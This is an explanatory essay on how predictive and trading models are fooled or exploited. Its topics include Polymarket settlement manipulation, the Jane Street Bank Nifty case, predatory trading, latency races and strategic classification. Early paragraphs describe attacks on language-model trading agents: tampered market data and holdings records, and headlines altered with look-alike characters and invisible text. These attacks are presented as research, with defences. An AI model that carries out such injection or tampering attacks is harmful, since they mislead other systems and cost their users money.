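### Attacks on trading models

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict short-term price moves from recent snapshots of the order book. They then calculated which extra orders an attacker could place to change a prediction, and limited the size of the orders to keep the attack cheap. Small, carefully chosen orders could make the models predict wrongly.

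In *A Word is Worth a Thousand Dollars*, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested a similar attack using text. Their three target models predicted share prices partly from tweets. The attacker added a copy of an existing tweet, with a small change of wording that kept roughly the same meaning for a human reader. This often changed the prediction and caused substantial losses in a trading simulation.

Later tests used trading agents built on large language models. *TradeTrap* (2025) replayed historical American share prices to these agents and tampered with one part of each system at a time, such as its market information or its record of what it owned. Small changes led some agents to put most of their money into a few shares and take large losses. Some of these attacks require access to the victim's system, which a rival trader would not normally have.

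Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) assumed a weaker attacker in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*. Their trading system combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of news headlines, and the attacker could alter headlines on only one day in 14 months. One method replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, so that the model failed to recognise the company. Another added text invisible to human readers but not to the model. In the worst case this cut the system's annual return by 17.7 percentage points.

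These experiments show that a model can be accurate on ordinary data and still be easy to fool. They give much less evidence about whether the attacks would be profitable. All of them replayed past data, so other traders couldn't react, and they mostly measured the victim's loss rather than the attacker's profit. A single trading firm's mistake may barely move the price of a large company's shares, which would leave the attacker little profit. Some attacks are also easy to block. For example, a firm can remove hidden text and unusual characters from headlines before its model processes them.

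### The Jane Street case in India

In July 2025 India's market regulator, SEBI, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of moving share prices to profit from options. The order, which the National Stock Exchange of India circulated as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. Call options on the index gain value when it rises, and put options gain value when it falls. On days when these options expired, many more people traded them than traded the shares. On one such day, 17 January 2024, about 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options, while 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares. Adjusted for how strongly options respond to the index, the options market was 353 times as large by value as the market in the 12 shares.

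The index opened sharply lower that day, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. The regulator describes two stages:

1. From 9:15 to 11:47, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the banks' shares and futures, which supported the index. Calls became more expensive and puts cheaper. The firm sold calls and bought puts, building a bet against the index equivalent to 321 billion rupees, over seven times its purchases.
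2. From 11:49 until the close, it sold practically everything it had bought. It lost money on these trades, but the index fell and the options gained more.

The firm made 7.35 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options that day. If the allegation is right, the purchases were a costly false signal to option traders who used the index as a guide. The regulator found a similar pattern on 14 other days. It also alleged that on three more days the firm had traded heavily late in the day to move the closing level that determined what its options paid.

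Jane Street denies manipulation and says its trades were ordinary index arbitrage, buying the shares and selling the index when their prices diverge. The regulator's best reply is that the two positions differed too much in size, because arbitrage needs positions that roughly offset each other. In October 2026 the firm's lawyer told a tribunal that the index shares had moved regardless of the firm's trading and had risen when it sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

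Some of the regulator's figures are weaker evidence than they seem. It credits the firm's purchases with pushing ICICI Bank's shares up by 1,653 rupees in one morning, and everyone else with pushing them down by 1,659, although the shares traded at only about 990. The measure adds up the difference in price between each trade and the one before it. A purchase at the selling price that follows a sale at the buying price therefore counts as an upward push, even if neither quote has moved. The total shows that the firm bought aggressively, but doesn't measure how far it moved the price.

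The index rose about 600 points in the first eight minutes, while the firm was buying. But 240 of those points came in the first minute, when, by the regulator's own measure, other traders accounted for nearly all of HDFC Bank's rise. The regulator also began its search with the firm's 30 most profitable days in these options, so the days it examined aren't typical of the firm's trading.

Two 2024 reviews, by the exchange and a department of the regulator, found no proof that the firm had moved the index to benefit its options, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street 'manipulation' case on 21 October*. The reviews covered only 16 and 17 of the 27 months in the later order, Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reported. The regulator barred the firm from trading but lifted the ban after the firm deposited the alleged gains of 48.4 billion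 rupees, about $500 million. By October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India, and the allegations remained undecided. That month the tribunal heard the firm's request for more of the regulator's records and reserved its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*.

### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

This kind of manipulation is easier to study on Polymarket, a prediction market that records every trade on a public blockchain. In February 2026 it launched a contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at least as high as at the start. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price up to or above its starting level. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for such pushes in about 16,000 periods over eight weeks.

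The researchers measured trading on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, because its price closely tracks the average price across exchanges that decides the contract. After the launch, the gap between purchases and sales in the last ten seconds grew by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. The increase was almost four times as large when the contract was still close to even odds, which is when a small push is most likely to change the result. Within ten seconds, about a quarter of the last-second price move reversed in these close cases, and a tenth in the others, whereas a move caused by real news should have lasted.

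Dai and colleagues then labelled a period as manipulated if its final burst of trading, relative to the period's usual level, was among the largest tenth. In some of these periods, Polymarket's prices gave one side at least a 90% chance of winning ten seconds before the end. That side lost 34% of the time when the burst went against it, compared with 1% in normal periods. A model that forecast Bitcoin's ordinary movements perfectly would have been badly wrong about these contracts.

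Pushing the price of Bitcoin can cost less than it earns. Among contracts near even odds, the less likely side won 41% of the time in normal periods and 65% when a burst of trading favoured it. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts on that side, each paying $1 if it wins, and buying enough Bitcoin and selling it again costs $1,100 in fees and losses. If the push accounts for the whole 24-point difference, it adds $2,400 to the trader's expected payout.

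The 34% figure doesn't prove intent, because a burst of honest selling would also overturn some results. Market makers who have sold the contract might also buy Bitcoin as a hedge. Dai and colleagues reply that a nearly decided contract hardly responds to Bitcoin's price, so its seller has almost nothing to hedge, and that market makers would normally build up a hedge during the period instead of waiting for the last ten seconds.

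They also identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and roughly broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. But they selected these accounts partly because each had made at least $2,000 in the manipulated periods. Some would have met that threshold by luck, so the $8.2 million probably overstates what manipulators earned.

The best evidence came in August 2026, after the first version of the study had appeared, when Polymarket began settling the contract on Bitcoin's average price over a period it soon set at 60 seconds. With a 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. The bursts of trading largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer helped the less likely side win. Even under the old rule, 15-minute contracts had shown only a 7% increase in last-second trading and no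 reversal. A longer contract gives the price more time to move away from its starting point, so a push of a given size rarely decides the result. These findings make deliberate manipulation very likely, although they can't show which accounts did it.

### The Paris thermometer

Someone is suspected of tampering with the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, which could decide bets without moving a market price. Polymarket's contracts paid according to the highest temperature that the airport's weather station recorded each day. Shortly before 6 p.m. on 6 April 2026, bettors gave 18°C a 95% chance of being the day's maximum, according to Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo*. About an hour later the reading jumped by around four degrees and soon fell back. An account opened two days earlier turned a few tens of dollars into $14,000.

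The reading jumped again on 15 April, rising from 16.9°C to 21.9°C after the evening had begun to cool. The market's estimated probability of a 22°C maximum went from 0.1% to 95% in half an hour. The Straits Times reported that one trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the maximum would not be 18°C. People bet about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, more than double the usual amount for each day.

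The circumstantial evidence is strong. No neighbouring station recorded either jump, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). Humidity also dropped abruptly on the second evening, as it would if somebody had heated the air around the sensor. The French weather service inspected the station and then complained to the police. Members of a weather forum suggested that somebody had used a battery-powered hairdryer, according to Kennedy and colleagues. None of these reports confirms the cause or names a suspect.

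The case also produced an ordinary data error. The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike* gave the jumps as 39 and 41 degrees Fahrenheit. The temperature rose by 4°C and 5°C, which is about 7 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit, but the article converted those figures as if they were temperature readings. Nobody gained from this mistake, and anyone can correct it by checking the station's data.

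A trader relying on a sound weather model would have lost money on both evenings. Suppose the model correctly puts the chance of a natural 22°C at 0.1%, and the trader sells a $1 contract on 22°C for one cent. The trader expects to make 0.9 cents if nobody interferes, but a 0.9% chance of successful tampering would cancel that profit. More weather data wouldn't help estimate the chance of tampering, which depends on who can reach the sensor, how much they can win and how likely they are to be caught.

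Polymarket let the payouts stand and on 19 April switched its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget airport. Ta Nea reported that critics argued the switch was meaningless because the contracts still depended on a single data provider. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the site (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*). Polymarket was contesting the ban in August, when Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026) described wider accusations against it, including that its contracts could tempt people to start fires to win bets.

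### Can a manipulator make a market more accurate?

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that an attempt to distort a price can make it more accurate. A manipulator who trades at wrong prices loses money to better-informed traders, which gives others a reason to become informed.

Their model builds on one that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's model, one trader knows a contract's true value, others trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. Let $\sigma_v$ be the standard deviation of the value and $\sigma_u$ that of the uninformed orders. The informed trader's expected profit is then

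$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_v\,\sigma_u.$$

If $\sigma_v$ is 10 cents and $\sigma_u$ is 1,000 contracts, the informed trader's profit is $50. If the research costs $60, nobody will do it, and the price stays at the market maker's initial estimate, with a typical error of 10 cents. If a manipulator then enters the market with orders that also have a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts, and nobody can predict their direction, the variances add and $\sigma_u$ rises to about 1,414. The informed trader's profit rises to about $71, which makes the research worth paying for. In this model informed trading removes half the variance of the error, so the typical error falls to about 7 cents. If everyone knows which way the manipulator wants to push the price, the market maker allows for it when setting the price.

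Experiments give the argument some support. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) ran laboratory markets in which some traders had a reason to push the price up. As Dai and colleagues summarise the results, the other traders expected the biased orders and discounted them, and prices stayed as accurate as before. Rhode and Strumpf (2008) found that known attempts to manipulate real prediction markets moved prices only briefly. This is weaker evidence because successful manipulators have good reason to keep quiet. The argument also holds only if other traders have enough money to bet against the manipulator and can find out the truth at a reasonable cost.

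It doesn't cover a tampered outcome, because it depends on the traders who correct the price eventually getting paid for being right. In an ordinary prediction market on an election, they do get paid, since a manipulator can change the price but not who wins. In Paris, a trader who sold the person with the heater a 22°C contract for 5 cents, thinking that was far too much, lost 95 cents. The more confidently such traders correct the price, the more contracts the manipulator can buy cheaply. Traders who suspect tampering can buy the same contracts, but this makes the price a better forecast of the tampered reading and a worse one of the weather.

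Hanson and Oprea's argument applies again if changing the outcome costs more than the manipulator can win. If a contract settled on the middle reading of three weather stations, a cheat would have to heat two of them at once. Similarly, when Bitcoin's price is averaged over a minute, a manipulator has to push it for longer. Larger bets need more protection, because larger winnings can pay for more expensive tampering.

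## When others can predict the model's next move

A trader that uses a predictive model can lose money even if all the model's data are true. If others infer enough of the model's rule to predict when the trader will buy or sell, they can trade first.

### Purchases that everyone expects

Index funds follow published rules. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, for example, holds the index's shares in proportion to their market value. When the index's owner announces, usually some days ahead, that a company will join, everyone knows the funds will soon buy its shares. Most funds buy at the closing price just before the change takes effect, because the index uses that price and investors judge the funds by how closely they match the index.

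Suppose the funds need ten million shares, which cost $50 each before the announcement. Other traders buy them in advance at an average of $51 and sell them to the funds at the close for $52. The traders make $10 million at the funds' expense. The index also adds the stock at $52, so the funds match it and the loss doesn't appear when investors compare the funds' returns with the index's.

The cost of index funds' predictable buying seems to have shrunk. Greenwood and Sammon found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* that joining the S&P 500 raised a share's price by more than 7% in the 1990s but by less than 1% in the 2010s, even though index funds had grown enormously. One reason is that many new members come from an index of medium-sized companies, and funds tracking that index have to sell the shares just as S&P 500 funds buy them. More traders may also have learned to buy the shares in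 advance and compete to sell them to the index funds. Predictable orders can therefore attract traders who make them cheaper to carry out, as well as traders who exploit them.

### Selling alongside someone who has to sell

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, modelled which of these happens when a large trader is forced to sell. In their model, a few large traders such as hedge funds own part of an asset, and long-term investors own the rest. The long-term investors will hold more only at a lower price, so the price is

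$$p = \mu - \lambda(S - X).$$

Here $\mu$ is the asset's expected final value, $S$ is the total number of shares, $X$ is the number the large traders hold, and $\lambda$ is how far the price falls for each extra share that long-term investors must hold. Each large trader can hold only a limited number of shares.

In their numerical example, with prices given here in dollars, $\mu$ is 140, there are 40 shares, and $\lambda$ is 1. Two large traders hold eight shares each and can hold up to ten, so the price starts at 140 − 24 = $116. One runs into financial trouble and has to sell all its shares, and the other knows it.

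1. Both traders sell their eight shares at the same speed, and the price falls from $116 to $100.
2. The distressed trader has nothing left to sell, so the price stops falling.
3. The other trader, the predator, buys ten shares, and the price recovers to $110.

The predator sold eight shares at an average of $108 and bought eight back at an average of $104, for a profit of $32. The distressed trader received $864. If the predator had held on to its shares, the price would have fallen only to $108 and the distressed trader would have received $896. The distressed trader therefore lost an extra $32, which equals the predator's profit. The long-term investors bought and sold at the same prices, so they broke even.

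The distressed trader may wrongly forecast its own costs. In normal times, each share it sold would lower the price by $1, and a model trained on those times would value the position at $896. When the predator sells too, the price drops by $2 for each share the distressed trader sells. Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish this from manipulation because the predator profits from the distressed trader's effect on the price, not from its own.

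Predators do less harm when there are more of them, because each wants to buy back before the others do. In a second example, a third of the large traders are in distress, and the group's total holdings and capacity are the same regardless of its size. The model's formulas imply that the price falls $3.33 below its later level with two predators, 83 cents with six, and 26 cents with 18. If the healthy traders have enough spare capacity, they start buying immediately and nobody preys on the seller. These results fit the shrinking cost of index changes, although index funds mostly buy by choice, not in distress.

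Predators can also cause the distress. A fund may have to sell if its wealth falls below some limit, and selling by others can push it there. The historical evidence is mostly anecdotal. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite a press report that in 1998, banks that knew the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was in trouble sold the same assets it was selling. They also cite the official report on the 1987 crash, when many institutions followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which required them to sell as prices fell. According to the report, other firms sold first because they expected these sales.

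### Quotes that reveal a position

A market maker can reveal its next move through its prices. If it has bought more than it wants to hold, it will lower both quotes to attract buyers and discourage sellers. A market maker that normally buys at 99.99 and sells at 100.01 might move to 99.985 and 100.005. A client who knows that the market price is still 100.00 can infer that the market maker needs to sell. The client can then sell elsewhere first, which lowers the price of what the market maker still holds. Traders call the shift in quotes "skew" and call the people who look for it "skew sniffers".

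Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading*, worked out how a dealer should respond if it can show different prices to different groups of clients. Holding an unwanted position is now more dangerous, so the dealer has reason to skew its quotes more and get rid of the position sooner. But skewed quotes reveal its position to sniffers. The dealer should therefore increase the skew for ordinary clients and reduce it for sniffers who rarely trade. It should still skew its quotes substantially for sniffers who trade a lot, because their trades help reduce the unwanted position.

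In simulations of a busy currency market, a dealer that ignored the sniffers made less money than it would have without them. A dealer that showed sniffers no skew recovered the profit but took much more risk, especially when sniffers did most of the trading. A dealer that used the recommended quotes earned more than one that ignored the sniffers, and also reduced its risk.

This result depends on the sniffers reacting to quotes by a fixed formula the dealer knows. Barzykin and colleagues note that the dealer may earn more than it would without sniffers, because it can now steer the market price with its quotes. Real sniffers who kept losing money this way would presumably stop trusting the quotes. A real dealer would also have to work out which clients are sniffers, which the model takes as given.

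### A market maker that knows about a large order

Large investors usually split an order into small pieces to avoid moving the price. The simplest method is to trade equal amounts at regular intervals, but this makes the next trade easy to predict. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) simulated an investor using this method against a market maker trained by trial and error using rewards (reinforcement learning). The investor traded about one unit a second, or about 5% of market volume, and started halfway through the market maker's 300 seconds of trading. The market maker had information on whether the large order was present and whether it was a purchase or a sale.

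The market maker learned to profit from the investor's purchases but not from its sales. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures average profit relative to variability, rose from about 40 before a large purchase to 150 during it. When the investor was selling, the ratio fell from about 38 to −5. Surprisingly, the investor's costs were lower when the market maker was present. Purchases cost 0.24 basis points more than the price at the start of the order, compared with 7.05 when the market maker was absent. For sales, the cost was 2.31 basis points instead of 10.36.

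These figures show that a faster trader can profit at the expense of people other than the slower trader. They don't show that the investor gained from being predictable. The comparison was with a market without this market maker, and adding a market maker might lower the investor's costs whether or not it had information about the order. The investor also traded for the full 300 seconds in the market without the market maker, about twice as long as in the market with it, which may have raised its costs. A fairer test would use the same order and the same market maker, with and without that information.

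The profit on purchases is also weak evidence of skill. During training the market maker tended to hold a positive inventory, with a median of six units when the investor bought and four when the investor sold. Anyone holding the asset would gain while a large purchase pushed the price up and lose while a large sale pushed it down. Jafree and colleagues ran only 20 tests in each direction, and they used an earlier version of the market maker because further training had made its behaviour less like what they expected.

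### Stale quotes and the race to hit them

A market maker's next move is most predictable just after public news. If the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, every market maker in a fund that tracks the same index will raise its quotes. Until a market maker does so, the price of its old offer to sell is too low. Fast traders race to buy at that price, and the market maker races to cancel the offer.

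This differs from the adverse selection in Glosten and Milgrom's model, where the counterparty has private information. Here everyone sees the news, but the exchange processes messages one at a time. If five equally fast firms react at once and one of them is the market maker, it will cancel its old quote in time in only one race out of five. It has to widen its spread to cover its losses in the other four. Each firm also has a reason to spend money on being slightly faster, although the public doesn't learn the news usefully sooner.

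Researchers used to struggle to measure these races because exchanges' usual data leave out failed orders, and therefore the traders who lost. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the shares of 350 large companies, including attempts to trade or cancel that arrived too late. The data covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

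| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most active firms | 82% |

The winner lost money in about a fifth of races, measured one second later. In about 4% of races, the first loser's message had reached the exchange before the winner's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order.

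Each prize was small, but total race profits came to 0.53 basis points of all trading outside races, while investors paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues concluded that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. They estimated the total at stake in the world's share markets at about $5 billion a year. The London measurements are very strong evidence that the races happen, but they extrapolated the global figure from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, and the firms' technology has changed since 2015.

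### Speed bumps and batch auctions

A speed bump is a deliberate delay between the moment an exchange receives an order and the moment it acts on it. Delaying every order equally leaves the same firm in front. An asymmetric speed bump favours the market maker by delaying some orders and not others. VoxEU's *Asymmetric speed bumps* gives the example of an exchange that delays everything except cancellations, so that a market maker can withdraw a stale quote even if its message arrives slightly after an order to trade. In 2015 the Toronto exchange TSX Alpha began delaying orders that would trade immediately by a random one to three thousandths of a second, according to Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*

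There is some evidence that such delays protect market makers. In *Securing Passive Liquidity*, Le Moign (2024) studied an asymmetric delay that the derivatives exchange Eurex introduced in 2019. She compared options on French shares before and after the change, and with trading elsewhere, and found that the delay reduced adverse selection and improved liquidity, making it easier or cheaper to trade. The evidence on American exchanges is mixed. Zhu (2022) found that a delay on the Investors Exchange (IEX) improved the market, but one on NYSE American made little difference. The IEX delay applies to all incoming orders, but the exchange itself adjusts some resting orders without delay, which protects them from trading at stale prices.

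Speed bumps do less to end the race for speed. Khapko and Zoican set up a laboratory market in which participants could pay for faster technology. Asymmetric bumps reduced spending on speed by only 20%, and symmetric ones did not reduce it at all. Market makers still want to be fast enough to cancel their quotes during the delay.

The main objection to asymmetric bumps is that they let market makers withdraw a price after an investor has sent an order to accept it. Market makers could then display better prices than they intend to honour when the market moves. In 2020 the American securities regulator rejected an asymmetric bump proposed by the exchange operator Cboe, finding that Cboe had not justified treating the two sides differently. A bump on one exchange may also send the best-informed orders to other exchanges, which would improve the first exchange's figures without improving the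 market as a whole.

Frequent batch auctions would reduce the advantage of speed. Eric Budish and two colleagues proposed in 2015 that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trade them all at a single price. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, or about one time in 10,000. If several traders wanted to buy at a stale price, they would have to outbid each other, so most of the gain would go to the seller instead of the fastest buyer.

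The objections to batch auctions are mostly practical. Existing exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, and a new exchange that runs auctions has to attract traders away from markets where they can trade at any moment. A firm that offsets a trade in one market with a trade in another also takes a risk if it has to wait for an auction. The estimated 17% saving does not include any such costs. Auctions would probably still remove most of the profit from tiny speed advantages, which speed bumps have not been shown to do.

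### Baiting the bots on Ethereum

Traders who exploit other people's predictable orders can be predictable themselves. On Ethereum, a public blockchain, many transactions are visible before they take effect. When someone is about to buy a large amount of a token, a sandwich bot buys some first and sells after that purchase raises the price. If the bot buys at $1.00 and sells at $1.04, part of its profit comes from the higher price the other buyer paid.

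In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from such bots in 12 seconds. They ran several validators, the computers that take turns to add blocks of transactions to the blockchain. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* describes how they set the trap:

1. The brothers published eight bait transactions, which appeared to be large purchases of rarely traded tokens.
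2. The bots prepared to buy the tokens first and sell them afterwards, and sent these orders privately for inclusion in the next block.
3. The brothers' validator, whose turn it was, signed a header for the block with two important fields set to zero. The header was invalid, but the software that held the block didn't check those fields and revealed the bots' orders.
4. The brothers built a new block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens. The bots paid them about $25 million for tokens that they could not resell.

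The brothers paid a penalty of one ether, then worth about $1,800, for the invalid signature, as Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial* reported. The bait worked because the bots were predictable, but the brothers also needed the software flaw. The bots' purchases were supposed to go through only together with the trades that made them profitable, and the flaw let the brothers separate the two.

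American prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related crimes in May 2024. They argued that the whole scheme was a deception, and the bots' owners testified that they would not have allowed the trades if they had known what would follow, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. The defence replied that proposing a transaction is not a promise about the order in which it will take effect. The jury could not agree on a verdict in November 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reported that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026.

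Clarke ruled that the prosecution had not shown a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. She did not rule on whether the brothers' conduct was right or broke some other law. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), she distinguished the bait from spoofing, which takes place on regulated markets whose rules forbid it. Ethereum had no comparable terms of use. The law may therefore offer the owner of a trading bot little protection on such a network, and the bot has to be safe even when someone designs a transaction to trigger it.

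### Moving just past a threshold

The same problem arises outside markets whenever people know roughly what a model rewards. *Strategic Classification*, a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues, presents a general model of it. In it, a decision-maker announces a rule, and people then change their measured features if they gain more than they lose by doing so.

In the simplest case, everyone whose score reaches a threshold $t$ receives something worth $b$, and raising one's score costs $c$ per point. Someone with a score $x$ below the threshold will raise it if

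$$c(t - x) \leq b, \quad \text{or} \quad t - x \leq \frac{b}{c}.$$

Everyone within $b/c$ of the threshold therefore moves up to it, and nobody has a reason to go further.

In a simple example, a lender's applicants have true scores spread evenly between 500 and 700. Those at 600 or above repay, and the rest default. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and raising the score by a point costs $25 without making repayment any more likely. If the lender sets the threshold at 600, applicants will pay to raise their scores by up to 40 points to reach it, so everyone with a true score of at least 560 gets a loan. The lender approves 70% of applicants, and two in seven of those approved default, although the rule made no errors on the original data.

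A lender that expects this can set the threshold at 640, so that only people with a true score above 600 will find it worthwhile to reach it. The lender is as accurate as before, but creditworthy people between 600 and 640 now have to spend an average of $500 each to get a loan. The correction also works only if everyone faces the same cost. An applicant who pays $50 a point can raise a score by only 20 points, so someone with a true score of 610 is turned away. At $12.50 a point, an applicant can raise it by 80 and get a loan with a true score of 560.

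### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A lender might hope to reach the right threshold by retraining whenever its data change. *Performative Prediction*, by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, analyses this process. A model with parameters $\theta^*$ is performatively stable if it is the best model for $D(\theta^*)$, the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta^*)}\left[\text{loss}(Z; \theta)\right].$$

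A model is stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss has a suitable shape. Suppose an outcome averages 10 plus half of the firm's last forecast. If the first forecast is zero, retraining gives 10, then 15, then 17.5, and approaches 20, where the forecast equals the average outcome. But if the outcome averages 10 minus one and a half times the last forecast, the forecasts go from zero to 10, then −5, then 17.5, and swing more and more widely around the stable point of 4 without settling there.

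A stable model may also be worse than one that allows for people's responses. Suppose a lender gains as much from each repaid loan as it loses from each default, and raises its threshold slightly whenever it loses money on average on the people clustered at the threshold. If it starts at 600, it will stop at 620, because the people clustered there have true scores between 580 and 620, and half of them repay, so the lender breaks even on them. Yet a tenth of all applicants still get loans and default, and the lender would make 25% more profit if it committed to 640 in advance. The profit it can secure by committing first is its Stackelberg value.

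In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to people's past behaviour can't reliably predict the effects of a new government policy, because the policy will change their behaviour. This is now known as the Lucas critique. For example, past data might show that unemployment is low when inflation is high, perhaps because firms mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand and hire more workers. If a government then raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, firms will learn to expect it and stop making the mistake. Lucas proposed modelling people's aims and knowledge, then working out how they would behave under the new policy. This works only if the economist gets those aims right.

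### Disclosures written for machines

Companies also respond to the models that investors use to read their reports. Sean Cao and colleagues report in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* that automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. They found that companies that could expect more automated readers produced reports that were easier for software to process.

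Companies also changed their wording. Investors had long measured the tone of a report by counting negative words from a general dictionary, but that list included words such as "liability" that are neutral in accounting. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for financial reports. Cao and colleagues found that companies with many automated readers then cut back on words from the new list, compared with negative words that appeared only in the older dictionary. If these companies had just been doing better, both kinds of words should have declined, so this is fairly good evidence that they were responding to the list. An investor who relied on a model that counted the listed words would have become too optimistic about these companies.

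### Improving or only looking better

Making a report easier for software to process helps its readers, but replacing a listed word with a milder one doesn't change the company's prospects. The lender's applicants face a similar choice. Paying off a debt may raise both an applicant's score and their chance of repaying the next loan, while moving the debt for a month to an account the lender can't see raises only the score. If a rule rewards both equally, people will tend to choose whichever is easier.

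A lender can therefore do better by ignoring a feature that predicts repayment well in past data but is easy to fake. The model will be less accurate on the old data, but more people may respond to it by paying off their debts. To choose the features, the lender has to know which ones affect repayment and which merely accompany it, and past correlations alone can't show this. John Miller and colleagues showed in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing a rule to encourage improvement is at least as hard as learning these causes.

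A lender can check whether a higher score reflects real improvement by following people who raised their scores from 570 to 600. They probably improved if they repay as often as people who had 600 all along, and probably changed only their scores if they repay just as often as people who stayed at 570. This comparison can mislead, because people who work to raise their scores may have been more reliable from the start. The lender can get better evidence by offering a random group of applicants help with paying off debt and comparing their later repayments with those of the other applicants. Keeping the scoring rule secret is a cheaper defence against faking, but applicants who don't know what the lender rewards also have less reason to improve on it.

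## Guarantees that hold for any sequence of data

The defences described so far require some information about opponents, such as what share of traders is informed or how hard it is for an applicant to raise a score. Some forecasting methods have proven guarantees that need no such information and hold for any data, even data chosen by an opponent. Most of these guarantees are only that the forecaster will do nearly as well as some fixed alternative, which may itself lose money.

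### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The guesser wins a dollar if the sides match and loses a dollar if they don't. Suppose the guesser uses a program that predicts the next side from earlier rounds, and the opponent runs a copy of it, sees the guess and shows the other side. Over 1,000 rounds, the program is wrong every time, however good its statistics are. Bubeck (2011) pointed out in *Introduction to Online Optimization*, for an equivalent game, that at least one of two fixed rules, always heads or always tails, would have been wrong at most half the time.

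A guesser who tosses a fair coin is right half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. The opponent may know that the guesser is tossing a coin, but not how the next toss will land. Stucchio objected that it is odd to assume an opponent can predict a program's plans but not the output of its random number generator. In practice the guesser has to keep the generator's internal state secret, or the opponent can again win every round.

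A mixed strategy picks among actions at random with set probabilities. In a zero-sum game, the minimax value is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. It is zero for the guesser in matching pennies.

The best probabilities depend on the payoffs. Suppose the guesser wins $3 if both players show heads and $1 if both show tails, but loses $2 if the sides differ. A guesser who chooses by tossing a fair coin loses an average of 50 cents a round to an opponent who always shows tails. If the guesser picks heads with probability $p$, the average payoff is $5p - 2$ against heads and $1 - 3p$ against tails. These are equal at $p = 3/8$, where the guesser loses an average of 12.5 cents a round against either. The opponent can prevent the guesser from doing better on average by showing heads with probability $3/8$, so the minimax value is −12.5 cents, and the best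 average result the guesser can guarantee is a small loss.

### Nearly as good as the best adviser

Most forecasters don't know the payoffs of a game this exactly, but they may have a list of rules or people whose advice they could follow. Suppose there are $N$ advisers and $T$ rounds, and each adviser's loss in each round is between 0 and 1. Regret is how much more the player lost than the best single adviser lost on the same sequence:

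$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{\ell}_t - \min_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{i,t}.$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is adviser $i$'s loss in round $t$ and $\hat{\ell}_t$ is the player's expected loss. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round shrinks to zero on every sequence. The best-known one is multiplicative weights:

1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. In each round, follow one adviser at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
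3. When the round is over, multiply each adviser's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is that adviser's loss and $\eta$ is a fixed learning rate.
4. Repeat from step 2.

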